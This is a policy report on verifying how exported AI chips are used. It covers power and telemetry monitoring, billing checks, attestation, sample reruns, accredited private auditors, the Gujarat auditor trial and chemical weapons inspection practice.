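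This is the largest limitation of all three methods because, according to Tang and Tran, cloud access is the easiest way for buyers to get around controls on shipments. If location checks make smuggling more expensive, some of those buyers will rent computing power instead.

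## Checking what a cluster computes without seeing the customer's data

A timed signal can confirm that a chip is in Singapore, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. In one day, the same chip can train a language model, answer users' questions and rank advertisements. All three jobs consist mostly of multiplying large matrices of numbers. They differ in the code, the data and the model, which the customer most wants to hide and the operator may never have seen.

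A checker can still learn something from less sensitive evidence, such as power use or bills. Much of the research on this problem is meant for treaties, so researchers often assume that a government with large resources is trying to cheat. A seller or auditor checking a commercial cloud will usually face a weaker opponent, but will also have less power to demand access.

### Power and utilization totals

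Every calculation uses energy, so power readings should limit how much work an operator can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that limit for Nvidia A100 chips and found it very loose. A single operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values the chip multiplied.

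Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and can confirm that they used a 16-bit format. Each one then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An operator can choose values that keep the cost at the low end, while the verifier must allow for the high end. The operator can spend the difference on hidden operations in an 8-bit format, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each:

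(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations for each declared one

The hidden work also needs time on the chip, so the operator can't always use the whole allowance. After accounting for this and for uncertainty about idle power, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that in the worst case the operator could hide work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. This figure can exceed 1 because the 8-bit format runs faster. In an attack they carried out, they hid 0.41 times that capacity. If that result held for a cluster of 8,000 chips, which they did not test, the operator could hide the work of about 3,300.

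Reducing the worst case to 0.059 required assuming that the verifier reran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, and restricting what the hidden work and the idle power could be. No verifier can yet observe the clock speed reliably.

Utilization has a similar weakness, because a chip can be equally busy with permitted and forbidden work. Totals are more useful for catching gross contradictions, such as a hall that draws 20 megawatts when its operator says the chips there are in storage.

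### Telling training from other work

Changes in power use over time reveal more than the total. During training, the chips compute, exchange their results, adjust the model's weights and start again. A large cluster repeats this cycle about once a second, and its power use dips during each exchange.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham searched for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter serving a whole data center. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

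The best disguise the researchers found was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but they still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small-scale test on real hardware, the disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. An operator could instead smooth its power use with batteries, which the study did not test. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

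A site meter can't identify which customer is training a model, so approved customers training lawfully would repeatedly trigger alarms. The meter would suit a data center that is only supposed to serve finished models, although other repetitive work could cause false alarms there too.

Readings from individual chips solve this problem, because the operator knows who rents each chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built a classifier to separate AI training from other work. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, and collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips. They contrast this with a method based on detailed performance counters, which makes a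 job take 13 to 54 times as long.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. The classifier did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting 43 to 87 percent of cases when it had not seen the particular disguise before. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread across several chips. That result is more relevant to large training runs, although the tests used at most eight chips.

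An operator that wants to police its customers could use this method now, because a customer renting chips normally controls only its own programs, not the system that takes the readings. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects some of the same readings, so Nvidia might be able to run a similar check.

A dishonest operator could forge readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that checking an operator would require tamper-resistant hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that do not depend on trusted firmware, but these provide only statistical signs of activity.

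A verifier could also attach its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Their improved classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed occasional small updates to a model into a stream of ordinary serving, and the classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that flagged the brief dip in power during each update raised that to at least 98 percent.

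A probe like this requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. It may also reveal more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. But their own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. A verifier could therefore collect much coarser data, which should give an attacker less information.

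Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that is built from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else. The verifier therefore needs no examples of forbidden training. On one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes hidden within permitted work, typically in three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

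The method depends heavily on honest recordings. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 recorded periods used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Leaving permitted work out of the recordings usually caused false alarms. When idle time was left out, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

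A cloud provider with thousands of customers could hardly record every workload they are allowed to run. The method would be more practical in a data hall with one fixed purpose, such as running the recommender systems that the November rule exempted, but Kimpson tested it only with a small language model.

### Billing and customer records

Bills are more commercially sensitive than a site's power total because they show customers' names and spending. Unlike power meter readings, they also show which customers have rented enough computing power to train a large model.

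Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is a useful yardstick. An operator could list every customer that has used more than 500,000 chip-hours in the past six months, equivalent to about 114 chips running continuously. A customer below that level could not have completed a fifth of a V3-sized run in that time on chips of the same speed. The operator could then examine only the listed customers more closely.

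The list would include companies that serve popular models as well as companies that train them, because their bills may look the same. Like the threshold in the November rule, the list would miss a customer that split its rentals among unrelated operators, unless someone could compare the operators' records.

The threshold would have to fall as training methods improve. A limit based on V3 would become too generous once developers could train an equally capable model with half the compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such improvements among the main difficulties for verification.

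### Network traffic

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights. Serving text requires much less communication outside the group of chips that holds the model, because questions and answers are small.

A verifier could look for this difference, but Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to prevent training instead. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. Customers could still serve text models efficiently, but training across many groups would be impractically slow. A single group of 128 chips would need about two and a half years for a V3-sized training run.

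A verifier could check a limit on the speed of connections between machines without reading any code or customer data. A visiting officer would have to inspect the cables and network equipment, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody changed them later. The limit might need tightening because researchers are learning to train models over slower connections.

Copying the traffic itself would reveal far more, because it can contain prompts, answers and parts of the model. A verifier that needs evidence about the content could instead ask for a cryptographic record of it.

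### Signed records of the software

Some modern processors can run a job in a protected area and sign a statement about the software that started there, a feature Nvidia calls "confidential computing" on its AI chips. The statement is an attestation, like the one Fleet Intelligence checks, but it covers the software that runs the job. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the system computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the verifier compares them with the values it expects.

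If chips kept these statements for every job, the verifier would have a log of which programs ran. But the verifier can identify a program from its hash only if it already knows that hash. If a customer writes its own software, the verifier sees an unfamiliar hash and can't tell whether the program trains a model or forecasts the weather. The method works better if the customer agrees to use a standard program that the verifier has already examined, such as one that can serve models but not train them.

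Even then, the signature covers only how the software started. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) warns that a protected job can still send data over the network or write it to disk, so the verifier must also check what the program does. The paper also describes how an operator could show different logs to different readers, or replace a recent log with an older, valid one.

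*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this method could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. It also reports that the protection did not yet extend to jobs spread across several AI chips, which would exclude any large training run. Both points rely on earlier work, so newer chips may do better.

Confidential computing can also make an operator's job harder, because it hides the customer's code and data from the operator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI development, argues that privacy and verification need not conflict. In practice, they will conflict if the customer's work is kept private and nobody installs a way to check what the cluster computes.

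### Rerunning a random sample

The most informative method is to repeat some of the customer's work and see whether the result matches what the operator declared. Researchers have proposed doing this in a secured cluster, a small group of computers that both sides trust not to leak anything. The process would work as follows:

1. The operator divides its work into short segments. For each one, it saves the code, the inputs, the settings and the output.
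2. It computes a hash of each saved record and sends the hash to the verifier at once. The verifier can't read the record from the hash, and the operator can't change the record later without changing the hash.
3. After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks some at random.
4. The operator delivers the matching records to the secured cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
5. The cluster reruns each segment, compares the output with the saved one, and tests whether the job followed the rules.
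6. It tells the verifier only whether each segment passed or failed.

If 1 percent of the recorded segments conceal undeclared work, a random sample of 300 segments has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for missing chips. The operator can't plan to keep undeclared work out of the sample because it commits to its records before it knows which segments the verifier will choose.

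Checking can require little rerunning. Rerunning 300 one-hour segments from an eight-chip server would take 2,400 chip-hours, or about a day and a half on a secured cluster of 64 similar chips. A large training run would need much shorter segments, because an hour on 4,000 chips is already 4,000 chip-hours. Rerunning a single one-second training cycle from those chips would take only about 1.1 chip-hours, but the operator would have to save a copy of the model to start the rerun from.

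As with missing chips, even a small share of misreported computation can be serious at a large site. One percent of a 100,000-chip cluster provides 8.76 million chip-hours a year, enough for three training runs the size of V3. The verifier would need about 3,200 samples for a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting of 0.1 percent, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

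### What has to be true for the rerun to work

The records must cover every chip. If an operator leaves out 500 chips, the verifier can test 10,000 samples from the others without learning anything about those 500. Recomputation therefore depends on a reliable count of the chips. It also depends on evidence accounting for each chip's hours, because an operator could otherwise declare a chip idle and use it for something else.

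Cankaya and colleagues propose to address part of this problem with a device placed where a data center's network connects to the outside world. The device would hash everything that goes in or out. An operator could still run a secret job inside the building, but it would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record. The device would also overwrite unused packet fields and control packet timing, since an operator could use either to send hidden messages.

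Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, would let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They have specified the device but have not tested it as a whole. It would not cover hidden radio transmitters or other secret connections.

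The rerun must also produce the same answer, but AI calculations can vary slightly with the hardware, the software version and the number of requests processed together. For cases where a company serves a model, *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which a verifier runs the same model with the same settings and random seed, then tests whether any differences are small enough to be numerical noise. Larger differences would suggest that the company used another model or changed the settings.

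Tolerating even a little noise lets the operator hide information, about 0.1 bits per token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step) by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would prevent this leak, but every part of the system would have to behave identically in the rerun.

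A commercial cloud operator would also have to store customers' code, data and models for as long as the verifier might ask for them. Customers would have to agree to this in their contracts, and many might choose another provider, particularly if American rules applied the check only to certain countries.

The secured cluster must also be safe from both the operator and the monitoring party, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, proposes that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The cluster would then have to be inside the operator's building, which protects the data but makes it easier for the operator to tamper with the cluster.

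A pass-or-fail answer can reveal secrets too if the verifier can choose the question. An official could ask whether a model has more than 200 billion parameters, then more than 300 billion, and soon work out its size. So both sides should agree on the tests in advance and let the operator's experts inspect the code that runs them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated a similar process with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from several organizations.

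### Six approaches and their readiness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment of these methods. The RAND working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on computing that involves thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Approach | Readiness | Main research needs or uncertainty |
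|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some are already common, but serious security problems remain | Verifying a job's code and model; checking that finished chips match their designs; getting chipmakers to adopt better ones |
| Taps on the network between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips | Proving from the traffic that only the declared job ran; building suitable taps and trusted clusters |
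| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Detecting work designed to fool the rerun; predicting a job's power use; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to use | How many people know about a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Relatively simple, with precedents | Whether staff can lie without detection |
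| National intelligence | Already in use for other agreements | How effective it would be; other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each approach could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that several together would be stronger. But they expect operators to be able to get around the technical approaches until the research and infrastructure improve substantially. The 2026 experiments made a start, mostly on sensors, but they used single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data centers. Nobody has yet shown how well the methods work in a commercial cluster with many customers.

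Methods that rely on people are more useful for exported chips than their place at the bottom of the table might suggest. A large training run needs engineers, and the operator's support staff may know which customer is running one. A former employee could tell BIS where to look. But if that employee lives in a country that punishes people for helping foreign investigators, a reward from Washington might not be enough to persuade them.

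Baker and colleagues also argue that checks on how chips are used could replace some restrictions on whole countries. IAPS made the same argument for location checks. The argument is weaker for a country that already receives chips without a license.

### Enforcing a rule against large training runs

If an approval or sales contract bars unapproved customers from carrying out large training runs, the operator must know who each customer is, how much computing it uses and whether it is training a model. Each method provides only part of this information.

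| Method | Contribution to enforcing the rule | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | Evidence of training somewhere on the site | Total power use and the rhythm of any training |
| Billing records | Customers with enough chip-hours for a large run | Customers' names and how much they rent |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Makes a large run impractical | The cluster's size and layout |
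| Readings from each chip | Evidence that a particular customer is training | How busy each customer's chips are, and when |
| Signed software records | Proof that a customer started an approved program | Which program each customer uses |
| Rerunning samples | Strong evidence of what a job was | Pass or fail, but the secured cluster receives the code, data and model |

The easiest solution is a limit like KAUST's on how many chips an unapproved customer can rent, because the operator then doesn't need to know what the chips are computing. An auditor could use billing records and lists of owners to check that customers stay within the limit. The drawback is that some lawful customers need many more chips than the limit allows to serve a popular model.

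The operator could offer those customers groups of chips with slow connections between the groups. The customers would get the capacity they need without revealing their code, and the auditor could inspect the network on a visit. If a customer objected to the slow connections, the operator could give it ordinary chips and use the chips' built-in readings to look for training.

The classifier will make mistakes, so the operator should not close an account over one suspicious reading. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier mislabeled other work as training about 3 percent of the time. The operator should look for signs of training across hundreds of chips for several days, then ask the customer to explain. Even an honest explanation might reveal an unreleased product, so the contract should limit who at the operator can read it.

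All of this can work with existing technology if the operator is honest. But an operator colluding with the customer can falsify the bills and chip readings, so an auditor would need independent evidence, such as its own power sensors or, eventually, recomputation. Customers would find these checks much harder to accept, so it would be reasonable to reserve them for operators that have given cause for suspicion.

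A rule about training also does not cover other misuse. The drug-discovery firm that designs nerve agents could use an already trained model on a few dozen chips. Its bills and power use would look normal, and it could run the same approved program for both drugs and nerve agents. Recomputation could expose the firm only if the agreed test examined the molecules, which are its most valuable secrets.

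## Accredited private auditors for exported chips

BIS has few staff abroad to count chips, read customer records and follow up odd power readings. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, March 2026) proposes that private firms do much of this work for a fee. BIS would accredit the firms, and foreign buyers of certain goods would have to hire one. According to Avellar, no accreditation system existed in August 2026. Avellar's report on verification also favors the idea, but Grunewald co-wrote it, so it is not an independent endorsement.

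### How the audits would work

The auditor would mainly confirm who has the AI chips and that nobody has moved them to a prohibited location. Auditors would normally visit at random, count the servers, and inspect a few closely. They could also develop cheaper methods.

Avellar describes one candidate, the random return request. The auditor names a few serial numbers, and the operator has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An operator in Malaysia that had sent its chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. Honest operators could comply, because data centers already swap out failed chips. But embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognize fakes.

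Site visits can be faked too. The defendants in the Super Micro smuggling case allegedly filled a site with dummy servers that had real-looking labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar advises inspectors to check the credentials of anyone who shows them around and to test that the machines run.

BIS would approve each auditor's plan in advance and could penalize the auditor for failing to carry it out. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to BIS. It would not be responsible for every chip it missed, which is reasonable because even a good sample can miss a theft. But an auditor could follow a weak plan perfectly and find nothing, so the scheme depends heavily on how well BIS reviews the plans.

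Avellar would have auditors send BIS photographs, serial numbers and a written report after every inspection. Aarne and Grunewald would require a report only when something looks wrong, which would keep more of a lawful operator's details out of government files. But BIS could not then tell a site with no problems from one the auditor had neglected. Auditors could solve this by sending a short notice after each visit with the date, the number of chips checked and the result, but no customer names.

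Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, manufacturers and start-ups could all apply for accreditation. BIS should not let a chipmaker audit its own customers, because that would repeat the problem with Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed.

BIS could create a license exception for buyers that use an approved auditor. Importers would accept regular inspections to avoid a license application, which takes an average of two months. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes looser restrictions on chips that have security features. BIS could also make an audit a condition of an ordinary license.

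### What the inspections would cost and catch

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that if auditors made 70 inspections a month per million AI chips, visiting larger sites more often, they would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They estimate the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

That is 840 visits a year at about $3,000 each, which seems low for a specialist who may have to fly in. But even at $30,000 a visit, a year of audits would cost only 0.05 percent of the purchase price, so cost is not a serious objection.

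The chance of detection is less certain, because it depends on the size of the site. If auditors chose sites strictly in proportion to their share of the million chips, a site with n chips would have this chance of at least one visit in six months:

1 − (1 − n ÷ 1,000,000)^420

The chance is about 97 percent for a site with 8,000 chips but only 34 percent for one with 1,000, even though 1,000 H100s exceed the amount of computing power that BIS now calls "significant". Auditors should therefore visit small sites more often than this formula implies, especially if the buyer is a new company with no track record. Even then, their sample could miss a small theft.

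At the fiscal 2025 rate of about 135 checks per officer, six or seven BIS officers could make 840 visits, though data center visits may take longer than the average check. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff just to run the auditor program. For the first million or two chips, hiring more officers might therefore work as well as using private auditors. Private auditors become more attractive as exports grow, because fees grow with the number of chips, while BIS must ask Congress to fund each new officer.

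### Auditors compared with other checkers

| Checker | Access to the site | Skill | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Needs the host government's consent | Investigators with access to intelligence | No commercial tie to the operator, but open to political pressure | Depends on Congress |
| Chip seller | By contract | Knows the hardware best | Wants the next order | Can grow with sales |
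| Host government | Under its own law | Varies by country | May own the operator or want its investment | Depends on its budget and interest |
| Accredited auditor | By contract or as a BIS condition | Can hire specialists | Weak if the operator chooses and pays it | Grows with fees |

A company's own staff can be stricter than outside auditors. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a global clothing brand that used several kinds of auditors to inspect its suppliers' working conditions, and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations than outside auditors did. But Nvidia inspects its own customers and could lose sales by reporting violations, whereas the clothing brand buys from the factories it inspects.

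Unlike a private auditor, the host government has the power to enter a building and seize records. But an Emirati inspector at G42 would be checking a company chaired by the country's national security adviser. A host government could also forbid private auditors to send their findings to Washington.

Auditors are best suited to routine counts and record checks. BIS should keep the cases that need intelligence or legal powers, and it must also check the auditors.

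### The Gujarat trial

Under the IAPS proposal, the importer would hire the inspector, giving the inspector the same reason to be lenient that KAUST's consultant would have if the university paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

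Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution control board. The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

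The auditors still produced unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

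- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

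Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 percent. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors.

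The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants. In the journal article, however, most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

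The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Better audits of AI chips would similarly do little to deter diversion if BIS rarely acted on them.

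In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. J-PAL reports that software now makes the matches so that neither auditors nor regulators can choose them. Plants pay a fixed fee.

### How far the trial applies to chips

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors in every third-party audit market have poor incentives to tell the truth, but they caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors. They tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. But the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

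The trial still suggests that accreditation alone is not enough. Gujarat certified its auditors, rotated them and threatened to disqualify them, yet many filed false reports. BIS should therefore also choose each importer's auditor, set the fee, and send its own officers to repeat some of the inspections.

Repeat inspections would be harder to interpret for chips than for pollution. Violations were common in Gujarat, so an auditor who reported that every plant was clean would soon be caught. Most data centers probably still have all their chips, so an auditor could stay at home, report that everything was in order and agree with nearly every repeat inspection. The reports would therefore have to contain details available only on site, such as signed replies from chips that BIS had selected that morning.

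BIS could also test auditors by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal to catch dishonest monitors this way. For example, BIS could work with an operator to remove 50 chips from a data center before an audit and see whether the auditor reports them missing. The operator would have to keep the test secret, so BIS should use operators it trusts.

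Bribery is a greater danger with chips. The IAPS cost estimate implies a price of about $50,000 per chip, so an 8,000-chip cluster would cost $400 million, while its auditor would earn about $20,000 a year. The gap between the highest and lowest fees in Gujarat was about $350 per audit. A bonus of that size would not deter an auditor from taking a large bribe, but criminal penalties and a different auditor for each visit might.

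Gujarat's regulator had authority over every plant in the trial, but about 30 percent filed no audit report in a given year. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not take part under the old system. BIS has much less power over a data center in another country. If audits are voluntary, the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to hire an auditor.

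### The testing requirement for chips bound for China

American export rules already require outside testing of some AI chips. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case license review for H200-class chips bound for China. It requires an independent laboratory to confirm before each shipment that the chips perform no better than the exporter stated in its application. The laboratory chooses a sample from the batch and tests it in the United States.

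The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States. It cannot be controlled by a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. It also cannot own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another.

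These criteria would also be a good starting point for data center auditors, but they let the exporter, which presumably pays, choose the laboratory. In Gujarat, the prospect of future fees was enough to distort auditors' reports. BIS could assign the laboratories at random at little extra cost.

A laboratory that measures chip performance has a much easier job than an auditor. The chips are in the United States, their performance doesn't change between tests, and another laboratory can repeat the measurements. Nvidia also has little reason to misstate the speed of a product that its customers and competitors can test.

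The rule requires outside testing where cheating is least likely, but no outside tester has to check how the buyer uses the chips after they arrive in China, when cheating is most likely. The buyer must screen its own remote users, and the exporter sends BIS a description of the screening procedures. The exporter must also verify that a cloud provider will not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS promises to "routinely" confirm the accuracy of "relevant elements" of the exporter's certifications, but it has little access to data centers in China, so the rule relies on the buyer's word about how the chips are used there.

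NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are essentially buyers' statements about themselves, which someone planning to divert goods will falsify. An auditor who only collected such letters would add very little. BIS could instead extend the rule to require an independent auditor to compare the buyer's customer list with its logins, bills and ownership records.

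Avellar proposes a similar audit for cloud providers, in which auditors would use allocation logs and bills to work out how much computing each large customer received. It would also help enforce the November 2026 limit on Chinese-owned customers. To catch customers who split their work among several clouds, Avellar suggests that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A firm that audited several providers could spot some of these customers itself if its contracts allowed it to combine the providers' records.

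### Who would hire an auditor without a license requirement

G42 can buy chips without a license until April 2027, so it would gain nothing from a license exception. BIS could instead make an accredited audit a condition of renewing G42's place on the list of approved entities. The November rule is a recent precedent for attaching duties to license-free sales. According to Morrison Foerster, its exemption for American-owned buyers includes a reporting condition.

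A seller could also require audits in its contracts, as Nvidia plans to do with its location software. Sellers' legal position gives them mixed incentives to do this. According to Avellar, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to chips that distributors resell unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. An audit could give a seller that knowledge and force it to give up a profitable customer. But a clean audit would help the seller show that it had been careful. BIS could encourage audits by announcing that it would count them in a seller's favor when setting penalties.

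Companies that BIS has already caught may have to accept an external audit. In December 2013, Amplifier Research Corporation agreed to pay $500,000 to settle 50 alleged violations involving unlicensed exports of amplifiers to China, India and other countries. BIS also ordered an external audit as part of the settlement, according to National Law Review's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Orders Company to Conduct External Audit* (2014). BIS could require the same of an operator that settled a case over AI chips, but the chips might be gone by then.

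Fear of such a case could persuade other companies to hire auditors earlier. Parisa Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, writes that findings like the recent criticism of BIS's checks in China often lead agencies to tighten enforcement.

Lenders may be more persistent, because they care about an operator's finances for as long as it owes them money. A bank that accepts chips as security for a loan wants to know that they exist and that the borrower still has them. It also has reason to worry about the Entity List, since a listed operator may be unable to buy replacement parts or keep its customers. Morrison Foerster's guide to the legal risks of the AI chip trade includes specific advice for financial institutions. But a lender may not object to a Chinese customer that pays on time, unless the customer creates a legal risk. An operator can also avoid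 lenders if its customers pay in advance, as Apex seems to have done with Megaspeed.

A company that insures chips against theft or war damage would want a list of serial numbers and evidence of any loss, which would make it harder for an operator in the UAE to sell its servers and claim a missile strike destroyed them. But the insurer would have little reason to investigate who was using the remaining chips.

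If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, it could create broader demand for audits, but sellers could choose another method, and the House committee's version would not require them to use accredited auditors.

The most dependable arrangement would be to pay for the audits when the chips are sold. At the IAPS estimate of $2.50 per chip per year, five years of audits would add $12.50 to the price of each chip, or $125 if the audits cost ten times as much. The seller could put the money into a pool held by BIS or an independent trustee, which would assign auditors at random. For all five years, the sales contract would give the auditors the right to enter the data center and read the necessary records. Neither the buyer nor the seller could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, and the audits could continue even if BIS later removed the license requirement.

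## Chemical weapons inspectors and the protection of trade secrets

A private auditor needs a contract or an export rule to enter a data center abroad. Chemical companies, by contrast, have had to admit outside inspectors since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty's member states run an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that commercial plants are not making weapons. Many of those plants use processes that would be valuable to competitors, so the negotiators wrote confidentiality rules into the treaty itself.

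### A routine inspection

Companies first declare their activities to their own government, which forwards the data to the OPCW. The declaration for the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Governments must also declare planned work with listed chemicals before the year begins.

The Convention lists chemicals in three "schedules". Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons such as sarin, and ingredients for them that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Companies must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of any one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

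The OPCW then picks a plant and notifies the government. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the notice period and the length of the visit, though the two sides can agree to a longer visit.

| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Normal limit on the visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

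Schedule 2 plants normally have a "facility agreement", which settles the scope of an inspection in advance. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the agreement covers the areas inspectors may enter, the records they may read, the instruments they may use and how they will handle samples. At other plants, the inspectors usually draw up their plan after a briefing on site.

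The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If they want a sample, plant staff normally take it while the inspectors watch. The team usually analyzes it on site, and the plant can keep part of it for its own tests. The government receives the preliminary findings within a day of the inspection and a report within ten days. The report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the government can add comments to it.

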